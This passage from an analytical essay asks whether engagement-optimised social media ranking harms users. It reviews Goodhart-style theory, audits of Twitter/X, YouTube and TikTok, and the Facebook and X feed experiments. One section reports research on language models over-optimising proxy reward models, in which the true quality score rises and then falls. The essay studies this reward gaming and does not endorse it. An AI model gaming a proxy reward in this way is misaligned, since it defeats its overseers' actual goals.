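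In a made-up example, revenue and quality start at 1 each, and variety and wellbeing start at 7 each. The squares of these values add up to 100, so the system can raise revenue and quality only by lowering variety and wellbeing.

| Revenue and quality, each | Variety and wellbeing, each | Total of all four | Loss per further unit of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 16 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 1 |
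| 7 | 1 | 16 | 7 |

The total rises from 16 to 20 and then falls back to 16. The last column follows from the constraint. If the included quantities are at x and the neglected ones at y, a small increase in x reduces y by x/y times as much. By the last row, the system loses seven units of variety and wellbeing for each unit of revenue and quality it gains. This model matches premise 3 more directly than the others here.

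The acceleration comes from using squares, though. If the four quantities, rather than their squares, had to add up to a constant, a gain of one unit in one would always reduce the others by one unit in total. The same goals would go neglected under either constraint. Attention might follow either one, and only measurement can show which.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem, which is more general, gives the conditions under which optimising any incomplete formula eventually takes the total below any given level. Extreme gains in some quantities cannot make up for extreme losses in others, and the neglected quantities can fall far enough. The second condition may fail in a feed, where variety can't fall any further once the feed shows the same thing every time. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* in 2020, and its summary of the reviews included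 a similar concern about how well the results apply to current real-world settings.

### The reward-model experiments

The best-known measurements of overoptimisation come from language models. In 2022, Gao and colleagues needed a goal they could measure cheaply, so they used a large reward model in place of human judgement and called its scores "gold". They then trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, which they did imperfectly, and optimised language models against these smaller models.

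As optimisation increased, the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted one formula for picking the best of n answers and another for reinforcement learning:

best of n: gold = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold = d(α − β ln d)

α reflects how fast the gold score improves at first, and β reflects how strongly the losses build up. Both depend on the size of the copy and the data used to train it. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

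Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For the best of n, the peak is at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β, and the score returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at 6.25 nats, or the best of about 1,400 answers. Undoing all the gains would take about 200 billion answers. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gains are gone at 2.7 times that distance.

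These curves imply disproportionate growth. The score the system was optimising grew roughly in proportion to d, so the shortfall in the gold score has one part that grows in proportion to the optimised score and another, βd², that grows with its square. Gao and colleagues attributed the proportional part to regressional Goodhart and the accelerating part mainly to extremal Goodhart. Larger copies had a smaller β, which they read as greater robustness. Kwa and colleagues think the gold score most likely fell because errors were larger on bad answers, since light-tailed errors independent of quality wouldn't make it fall.

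Aouad and colleagues ran new experiments of the same type in September 2026, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They varied the number of preference comparisons used to train the copies, from 600 to 300,000. In their theory, the best achievable improvement grows as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence in nats. Beyond a certain point, further optimisation gains nothing without more data, and more data helps only slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by about 40%. The measured peaks fitted this form very well. For the smallest copies, a plain ln M fitted almost equally well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit).

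M is the number of judgements about the goal itself. For a platform, the limit would therefore depend on the number of its scarce survey answers, however many clicks it has logged.

### What would tell the theories apart

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that severe overoptimisation is plausibly the default under strong optimisation, because the favourable cases need narrow conditions. They also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The theorems support their doubt about prediction, since small changes in the assumptions turn a steady rise into a collapse. Their argument that severe overoptimisation is the default is weaker, because jointly normal errors are benign over a wide range of correlations and no theorem here establishes which distributions are common in practice. A platform also doesn't have to predict the breaking point if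 it can strengthen its ranking in small steps and measure the results.

The amount of data needed depends on the pattern. In the example with severe posts, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.54% and 0.82% at the usual 5% significance level requires about 13,000 rated posts at each setting. Showing that the curve bends between the best of 10, 100 and 1,000 requires about 200,000 at each. An outside audit that rates a few thousand posts could therefore miss a real acceleration in severe harm.

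| Theory | What happens as ranking gets stronger | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line relation (regressional) | Average harm rises in proportion to engagement, and severe posts rise faster | Level harm per unit of engagement across at least three settings |
| Change at the extremes (extremal) | Average harm bends upward past some score | Harm ratings at each level of score, including the very top |
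| Heavy-tailed errors, independent of value | Value to users rises, then slips back towards that of a random draw | Survey ratings of top-scoring posts and randomly drawn posts |
| Errors largest on bad posts | Value to users can end up below that of a random draw | The same ratings, plus the size of the errors on good and bad posts |
| Neglected goals | Each unit of engagement may cost more variety or wellbeing than the last | Measures of what the formula omits, at each setting |
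| Producers adapting (adversarial) | Harm can grow even if the strength stays fixed | Months of data on new posts under an unchanged formula |

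## Does engagement ranking show people what they do not value? Evidence from audits

Premise 1 is that what people engage with differs from what they value. Testing it requires a measure of value that doesn't come from behaviour, such as a survey answer, and a reason to believe that measure when it conflicts with behaviour. Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more, because what people say they want may not predict what they do.

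### A model with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how people can keep choosing something they don't want. They describe a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. A host who takes this as a request for more will refill the bowl, though the guest may have been hoping someone would move it out of reach. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine.

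In the model, a user views posts one at a time, and one of two selves decides whether to continue. With probability p, a post appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides. It gets an average value of v from each post until it has had enough, which happens with probability 1 − q after each post. Viewing a post also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's gains and losses as the user's true welfare.

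A visit therefore has two phases. The reflective self enjoys 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v − W from each. The user then stays for as long as the impulsive self keeps responding, which takes p/(1 − p) further posts on average and costs W for each:

posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all.

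The platform can see how many posts the user views but not their net value to the user. In the following made-up example, W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9, so the user wants ten posts and gains 0.5 from each. The platform then picks posts with a stronger pull on the impulsive self. The third column shows what happens if only this pull changes, and the last column shows what happens if the posts also get better, with v rising by 0.4 × p.

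| p | Posts viewed | Net value, same quality | Net value, rising quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 (user quits) | 0 (user quits) |

In both cases, the platform's data look like a success until the last row, when the user, who has been viewing more than ever, suddenly leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in both cases the value of p that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net value of zero. If the platform had instead raised q, so that people wanted more posts, viewing would also have risen, and users would have been better off. The platform can't tell from session length alone whether it is raising p or q. The problem arises even though the platform in the model cares only about its users' welfare.

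This is a good argument for premise 1, but it doesn't support premise 3. In the third column, every extra post takes one unit of value from the user, so harm grows in proportion to engagement. The last column is an example of the case described earlier, in which satisfaction peaks although harm doesn't accelerate, because the benefit of better posts tails off while each extra post still does one unit of harm.

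Some experimental evidence supports the idea of two selves. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually wanted to read with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted to read. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences, and enjoyed them more. But they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. The extra enjoyment is a difficulty for the model, which gives no weight to the impulsive self's pleasure.

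### What Twitter users said about their feeds

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States through a crowd-working site and asked what they thought of the tweets the ranking had chosen for them (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed.

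Participants then rated all the tweets from both feeds, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they reported the emotions the author expressed, their own emotions, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged the author's hostility towards political opponents and said how the tweet made them feel about each side.

Earlier studies found that emotional tweets get more engagement, but people might follow emotional accounts. Comparing two feeds for the same person at the same moment largely removes this problem. The table gives the main differences between the feeds, in standard deviations.

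| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

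On average, users slightly preferred the tweets in the ranked feed, so this audit doesn't support the idea that engagement ranking generally shows people what they don't want. The ranked feed did so only for political tweets, which were also much angrier than those in the unranked feed. Still, the overall gain in satisfaction was tiny, while Twitter's own long-running test found that ranking had a large effect on how many posts people saw. The two results are in different units, but they suggest that much of the engagement that ranking adds is not especially valuable to users.

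I think the findings about content are fairly secure. Milli and colleagues got similar results when the language model GPT-4, rather than the participants, judged the tweets. But the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The audit also recorded reactions to single tweets at one point in time, so it doesn't show whether people's feelings about the other side stayed worse. To find that out, researchers need to assign people to feeds and follow them up, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did for seven weeks in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*.

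It is also hard to know how much of the difference came from engagement ranking itself. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the same data in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* to see which accounts gained visibility. They matched 188 left-leaning participants with 188 right-leaning ones. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter a few months earlier, appeared in the ranked feeds of 179 of these 376 people and in the chronological feeds of 94.

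The ranking made right-leaning accounts more visible, but this gain disappeared after the researchers controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether the account was verified and how much attention Musk gave it. These are correlations, and Musk's attention may have helped accounts partly by bringing them engagement. But they fit the finding that angry posts did well, and they illustrate that an audit measures the effect of a whole product.

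Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by what people said they wanted. They took the twenty or so tweets that each participant had rated and kept the ten that the participant most wanted to see. The resulting feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranked feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

Almost all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Participants seem to have objected more to hostility towards their own side than to hostility in general. The new feed also didn't significantly change how people felt about the two sides, compared with the engagement feed.

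Ranking by stated preference might therefore leave people with fewer opposing voices. But when the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility towards opponents fell a lot without an increase in tweets from the reader's own side. A platform could probably do better, because the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from. Engagement ranking had already picked half of them, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to promote.

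Rating tweets one at a time may also make people look more closed-minded than they are. The young adults interviewed for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) thought about the feed as a whole, including its balance of perspectives. Someone might say no to every tweet from the other party and still want a few in the feed. Survey answers are also a proxy for what people value, and a system that optimised hard for them could also go wrong.

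### Values and amplification on X

Researchers can ask people what they care about in general, rather than asking about individual posts, and check whether the feed reflects it. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, did this with 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. The popular claim quoted in the first section, that smarter algorithms drift further from what people care about, is based on this study.

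Participants reported their own values on a standard list of 19, which includes tradition, caring and personal security. A language model trained on human judgements then scored how strongly the posts in their feeds expressed each value. The researchers estimated how much expressing each value raised or lowered a post's chance of amplification into "For You", using only posts from accounts that the participants followed.

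Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between this list of amplified values and each person's own list. A correlation of −1 would mean the two lists were in opposite order.

The accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30 and no difference between the parties. The algorithm's selection from those accounts had a correlation of −0.15 with people's values. The table shows the second correlation for each party, and how well people's own engagement matched their values.

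| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values amplified into "For You" | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| The same, in a replication | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Values in posts the user liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Values in posts the user reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

The mismatch for Democrats held up in the preregistered replication. For Republicans, the correlation was close to zero both times and changed sign. So the finding that X amplifies what its users don't value applies to Democrats but not to Republicans.

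The correlations may also be less specific to individual users than they seem. Epstein and colleagues' description of their method suggests that they estimated one amplification score per value for the whole sample. Posts about tradition, security and obeying rules scored higher, while posts about caring, dependability and protecting nature scored lower. Anyone who rates caring highly would then get a low alignment score, even if the algorithm had learned that person's tastes well. Users may also find a post dull even when it expresses a value they hold. The estimate also leaves out posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, which make up a large share of "For You".

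Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People like and repost things that fit their values, but they sometimes reply to argue. Twitter's published 2023 weights made a predicted reply worth 27 times as much as a predicted like. If Democrats reply to posts they disagree with, the algorithm could learn to show them more such posts, and they would reply to those as well.

This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of these, which would be about 65. They say the mechanism still needs a causal test. In Li and Gao's reconstruction of the ranking, a large cut in the reply weight, along with the other changes, hardly altered the order of posts, which is weak evidence against the explanation.

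The press coverage went further than the paper. According to Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, the study found that people engage more with posts they disagree with than with posts they like. The figures for likes and reposts show the opposite for both parties, and likes and reposts together made up more than nine tenths of the engagement recorded. The article also repeats the claim about smarter algorithms, although the study covered only one algorithm over one period.

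*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found no relation where Epstein and colleagues found a negative one. Participants in the experiment chose the values they wanted their feed to promote, and the resulting order of posts was uncorrelated with the engagement order. By that standard, engagement ranking is no better or worse than shuffling the posts. This result is more consistent with the small overall gain in satisfaction on Twitter than with the idea that the algorithm works against its users' values.

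### Hiding toxic posts

If people linger over posts they dislike, removing those posts should reduce engagement. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* with 742 people, most recruited through Twitter ads. Each participant installed a desktop browser extension, which hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks for a randomly chosen group. The extension counted text as toxic if an automatic classifier scored it above 0.3, which means roughly that three people in ten would call it toxic.

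The extension hid 7% of the posts, comments and replies that this group would have seen, and it cut the average toxicity of what they saw by 73%. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%. An index of engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations, with smaller effects on Twitter and YouTube than on Facebook. People spent an extra 1.8 minutes a day on other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit.

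Toxic content holds people's attention, so optimising for engagement can favour it. But hiding most of it reduced the time these users spent on Facebook by less than a tenth, so toxicity accounts for only a small part of why people use the site. The true effect may be even smaller, because there was no comparison group with random posts hidden, and some of the drop could have come from the gaps that hiding posts left in conversations.

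A separate survey experiment with 4,120 people avoided this problem by showing some of them more toxic posts than it showed the rest. Those who saw more were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click through to the comments, a relative increase of 18%.

To test whether people value these posts, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues asked the survey participants how much money they would want for reading similar posts in future. There were signs that participants wanted more for a hateful post than for a neutral one, which suggests they disliked it. Swearing did not change the amount they wanted, and they found a profane post more entertaining than a milder version. The researchers called this evidence mixed, and they no longer mention welfare in the abstract they revised in May 2026.

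A follow-up experiment makes the answer even less clear. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit in a six-week experiment with 664 participants. They expected this might improve mental health, but symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Unlike the earlier experiment, this one included a group that had random non-toxic posts hidden, and that group's mental health didn't change.

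The researchers think the filter cut people off from their social surroundings. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds had more posts from ordinary users and fewer from big accounts. When a hidden political post had a clear affiliation, it usually came from the user's own side.

This is a single surprising result, and other teams should try to replicate it before anyone relies on it. The average changes on the clinical scales were also small, at 0.7 points out of 21 for anxiety. But the result shows why "toxic" is a poor stand-in for "unwanted". A rude post may come from a friend or be part of an argument that the user wants to follow. If hiding such posts makes people lonelier, they were getting something from them that neither a toxicity score nor their dislike of rudeness would reveal.

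### Extreme videos and user choice

The best-known fear about YouTube is that its recommendations lead people to extremist videos they wouldn't have looked for. To test this, researchers need to know what the same people would have watched without following the recommendations. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) approximated this with groups of four automated accounts.

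All four accounts first watched the same 60 videos, taken from a real person's viewing history, so that YouTube had the same information about each. One account then watched the next 60 videos in that person's history. The others followed fixed rules: one always watched the top sidebar recommendation, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage. The researchers repeated this for 125 histories. They deliberately included many people who watched far-right channels, although such histories made up only about 1% of the full sample.

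The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The difference was small for people who watched mostly centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos, although that group had only 17 histories. The videos also didn't become more extreme as the accounts kept watching. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage.

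Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences. I think that conclusion is slightly too strong. The real viewers saw YouTube's recommendations when they chose videos, so their histories don't show what they would have watched without a recommender. The experiment compares a person choosing with the recommender's help to the recommender running alone. It is good evidence that YouTube doesn't lead passive viewers towards extremism, but weaker evidence that recommendations play no part in what extreme viewers find.

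Other audits had found that automated accounts do drift towards extreme videos if they follow recommendations blindly. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) used a simulation to show how this could happen even if recommendations don't drive what real people watch. The simulated recommender suggests items that similar users have consumed. The catalogue contains 600 items on five topics, from far left to far right, and the two extreme topics appeal strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest.

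When simulated users clicked at random, extreme items took up a growing share of their recommendations. For users who started with one far-right item, the far-right share rose from about 13% to about 17% in twenty steps. When users instead chose items according to how much they liked them, they consumed no more extreme content, and on average less, than they would have picked from the whole catalogue on their own. Most users ignored the extreme items, so the recommender learned to stop offering them.

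Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that Japanese carpentry videos could behave the same way in the simulation, because the result depends on a topic having a small audience, not on its being political. They present the model as a possible explanation, not a realistic picture of YouTube. For example, it leaves out changes in people's tastes and producers who make videos to suit the algorithm.

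Experiments with real people also provide little evidence that partisan recommendations quickly change people's views. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, just under 9,000 people used a YouTube-like site where the researchers controlled the recommendations. More partisan recommendations had no detectable short-term polarising effect, but the experiments couldn't rule out long-term effects or effects on a small, vulnerable group.

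These studies are a serious problem for the claim that YouTube's ranking radicalises people in large numbers, which is one version of premise 2, but much less of a problem for premise 1. People can choose extreme videos without being glad to have watched them, and in Kleinberg and colleagues' model the impulsive self makes many of the choices. Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured how partisan the videos were. Measuring whether viewers valued them would require asking the viewers, as Milli's team did on Twitter.

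### What automated accounts can't show

Automated accounts are popular with researchers because they are cheap and need no permission from the platform. Researchers can also give them identical histories, which no two people have. The quality of this work has varied, and *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube's recommendations and problematic content, found that most studies hadn't accounted for personalisation.

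*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* describes an audit in which researchers had accounts watch either Democratic or Republican videos, then recorded what TikTok recommended. Over 27 weeks and more than 280,000 recommendations, the Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than the Democratic accounts did from theirs. The Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more content from the other side than the Republican accounts did, and much of it attacked Democrats. The researchers found that the popularity of the videos and channels, measured by views, likes, comments and shares, did not explain these differences.

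This doesn't rule out engagement ranking as the cause. TikTok ranks videos by how it predicts each viewer will respond, and outsiders can't see those predictions. A video with modest overall engagement may still do extremely well with one type of viewer. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* reports an audit of YouTube with 360 accounts that found the opposite skew. If engagement ranking always favoured one side, both platforms should skew the same way, so the explanation probably has more to do with each platform's users, videos and rules.

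An automated account also doesn't get bored, feel disgusted or decide that it has had enough. A person who comes across a disturbing video may skip it, which signals the recommender to show fewer like it. An account that watches everything to the end sends the opposite signal, and the simulation by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues shows that this alone can reverse a result. Some accounts now use a model of human behaviour to choose among recommendations, but the result then depends on how accurate the model is.

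An automated account doesn't value anything, so an audit that uses one can't show whether recommendations match what viewers value. If the account watches only violent videos and the recommender responds with more, that would serve a viewer who wants them but not one who can't look away, and both viewers would leave the same record.

Some audits appear to measure a dose-response curve, because they give accounts different amounts of harmful viewing. In *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak trained YouTube accounts on histories in which 0%, 25% or 50% of the videos were harmful. The accounts then watched recommended videos for 30 rounds. The researchers tested whether moving harmful videos down the list before an account chose one would change later recommendations, and on the homepage it did. In one comparison, the share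 of harmful recommendations rose by 0.6 percentage points without the reordering and fell by 0.9 points with it.

The three histories gave YouTube different amounts of evidence about what each viewer wanted, but its candidate videos, model and weights were the same for all the accounts. If accounts with a 50% history received more than twice as much harmful content as those with a 25% history, that would show how strongly YouTube responds to viewing habits, but not what happens when it optimises harder.

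Researchers also can't isolate the effect of optimisation strength by varying the number of videos watched. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared far-right histories of 30 and 120 videos, and homepage recommendations reflected the 120-video histories for longer. A longer history can strengthen optimisation by making predictions more accurate, but in an audit it also changes the kind of viewer the history represents to the platform.

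Audits could come closer to testing whether harms grow with optimisation strength by keeping account histories fixed while the platform changes. A team could run the same set of accounts before and after YouTube introduced a larger ranking model, then ask people with similar histories to rate both sets of recommendations. The team would still need YouTube to disclose how much engagement the new model had gained, which can't be measured with automated accounts.

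## Does switching engagement ranking on make outcomes worse?

Premise 2 is that engagement ranking makes some outcomes worse. Two large field experiments, one on Facebook and Instagram and one on X, tested this by randomly assigning people to a ranked or a chronological feed and surveying them weeks later.

### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

In August 2020, Meta placed survey invitations at the top of American users' feeds. Academics led by Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan, working with Meta researchers, then randomly moved some of the volunteers to a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December, while the rest kept the normal ranked feed. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Guess works. Iyer (2023) explains in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research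 Studies* that the team expected the chronological feed to reduce polarisation, but also to reduce political participation and knowledge of the campaign.

People used the platforms less without ranking. The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), the research team's own summary, reports that the ranked group spent 73% more time a day than the average US user, and the chronological group spent 37% more. So the volunteers were heavy users to begin with, and ranking raised their time by about 26% (1.73 / 1.37 = 1.26). People without ranking spent some of the time they saved on TikTok and YouTube.

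The content of the feeds also changed, though not all in one direction. The team reported the effect of switching to a chronological feed, so the table reverses their figures to show the effect of ranking on Facebook. The last column multiplies by 1.26, assuming that the number of posts people see is proportional to the time they spend.

| Type of content | Average share of feeds | Effect of ranking on its share | Effect of ranking on daily exposure |
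|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | −13% | +10% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | −41% | −25% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | +75% | +122% |

Ranking made Facebook feeds much more uncivil, which supports premise 2, but it also made them more reliable, which does not. Its effect on political content depends on whether one counts per post or per day. The effects on Instagram were weaker. Instagram's chronological feed contained 22.1% more content from untrustworthy sources than its ranked feed, and no less incivility.

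None of this had a detectable effect on political attitudes. After three months the two groups were about equally polarised, both in their views on issues and in affective polarisation (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other). Their political knowledge and likelihood of voting were also about the same. Other experiments in the same project had similar results. Removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6% without changing polarisation, though it left people knowing less about the news. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) also found that untrustworthy sources had no effect on attitudes.

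The null result applies to one heavy user losing ranking for three months while everyone else keeps it, so it doesn't rule out political effects of ranking. Three months is short compared with the years the participants had already spent on ranked feeds, and it is hard to change anyone's mind in the last weeks of a presidential campaign. The participants' friends also still had ranked feeds, which influenced what those friends saw and passed on. And as Milli and colleagues point out, the experiment couldn't capture any effect that ranking has on what people choose to post.

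Meta's involvement is another reason for some caution, though not a strong one. The company could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or logistical grounds, and the academics had the final say over what they published. Michael Wagner, the outside professor who evaluated the collaboration, thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence, but he also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked.

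### The dispute over the emergency measures

The finding about untrustworthy sources was later questioned because the experiment's comparison group, Facebook's ranked feed, changed partway through. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed's ranking, intended to limit the spread of claims about voter fraud. The published paper didn't mention these changes.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate how much the emergency measures mattered, using a separate Meta dataset that counts views of links to more than a thousand news outlets. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than in the rest of the year they studied. They concluded that these measures might account for a considerable portion of the 41%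 difference in the experiment.

A rough calculation suggests that they don't account for all of it. Without a 24% reduction, the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content would have been 1.32 times as high (1/0.76), but still 22% below the chronological feed's share (0.59 × 1.32 = 0.78). The reduction overlapped with only about 51 of the experiment's 91 days. Allowing for that, the ranked feed's share would have been about 32% below the chronological feed's.

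These figures are only a rough guide. In the experiment, a source counted as untrustworthy if it had two or more reports against it, while Bagchi and colleagues used an outside organisation's ratings of news outlets. They also inferred the effect of the measures from timing alone, because Meta hasn't disclosed when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each did. A surge of false claims after the election could have hidden part of the reduction, in which case the measures' true effect was larger than 24%.

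Guess and colleagues partly answered this criticism in the original paper by acknowledging that a different ranking system might have produced different results. But a reader would still have assumed that the study used Facebook's normal system. The researchers had preregistered their plan, but this didn't help because Meta had made no similar commitment about its algorithm.

The dispute matters for premise 2 mainly because Facebook's ranking in late 2020 combined predicted engagement with rules that pushed some sources down, and people who moved to the chronological feed lost both. The experiment therefore shows that a feed with engagement ranking and strong measures against misinformation contained less of it than a feed with neither, but it doesn't establish that optimising for engagement reduces misinformation. The experiment may also underestimate the effect on incivility. If the emergency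 measures held back angry posts about the election, Facebook's normal ranking would have raised incivility by more than 75%.

### Switching ranking on and off on X

The Facebook and Instagram experiment only switched engagement ranking off, but Gauthier and colleagues also switched it on for people who hadn't been using it. They ran their experiment on X between July and September 2023, without the company's cooperation, by using the setting that lets users choose between "For You" and a chronological feed.

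The survey company YouGov recruited active users in the United States, and 4,965 of them completed the study. At the start, 3,759 used the ranked feed, which is the default, and 1,206 used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. This created two experiments, one in which some chronological-feed users had ranking switched on and one in which some ranked-feed users had it switched off. About 85% of participants reported sticking to their assigned feed most or all of the time.

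The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, relative to people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
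| All policy and news questions combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Only the first five effects of switching ranking on were statistically significant. Engagement here is an index of survey answers about how people used X, not a count of clicks or replies, so it can't be used to measure optimisation strength.

Ranking moved opinions to the right. For example, 25.2% of users who had it switched on thought the investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The effect was a modest 0.12 standard deviations, but that is more than twice what Cunningham and colleagues describe as usual for broad measures such as polarisation. The shift came mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

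The combined index rose by 0.02 when ranking was switched off. It would have fallen by about 0.12 if switching ranking off had undone the effect of switching it on. The sample was three times as large, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

Gauthier and colleagues think the reason is that people follow new accounts while they use the ranked feed and keep following them afterwards. They used a browser extension to collect the first 100 posts from both of a participant's feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feeds and 14.6% of the chronological ones, while the share of liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. Posts by political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. Posts by news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. (*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), an experiment in which people spent a week on each of Twitter's feeds, also found less news in the ranked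 one, though of better quality. It changed people's exposure to news much more than their opinion of the platform.)

People who had ranking switched on became more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched, so someone who later turned ranking off would still see those posts. Switching ranking off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

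This could also explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram, where everyone in the experiment had started with a ranked feed. If most of the effect had happened years earlier and lasted, removing ranking for three months wouldn't reveal it. But this explanation isn't proven, because people who choose a chronological feed differ from those who keep the default. For instance, they are older, more educated and more interested in hard news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they couldn't adjust for personality, and people who like to control their own feed may react differently when they lose that control.

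A further difficulty is that ranking had been X's default for years, so many of the people who had opted out had presumably used it before. If its effects persist, these people should already have shown some of them. Two possible answers are that the ranking had changed under a new owner since they left, or that the effects fade slowly. An experiment with people new to the platform would better test the effects of first exposure, but Gauthier and colleagues didn't have one.

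### Why a change in opinion isn't automatically a harm

The X experiment is evidence that engagement ranking does political damage only if moving to the right on crime, immigration or Ukraine makes a person's views worse. Newspaper reports could easily lead people to cite it that way, but many others would say that such a move makes a person's views better. If the same experiment had moved opinion to the left by 0.12 standard deviations, most people on both sides would probably reverse their judgement of whether the result was a harm.

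A change in opinion isn't harmful in itself, since conversations, books and good journalism change opinions too. It might be harmful because of how it comes about or what else comes with it. People could come to believe false things, but the published outcomes don't measure this, because they cover priorities and judgements rather than knowledge of facts. People could also come to despise their opponents, but the experiment tested for this and didn't find it. Wellbeing didn't measurably change either.

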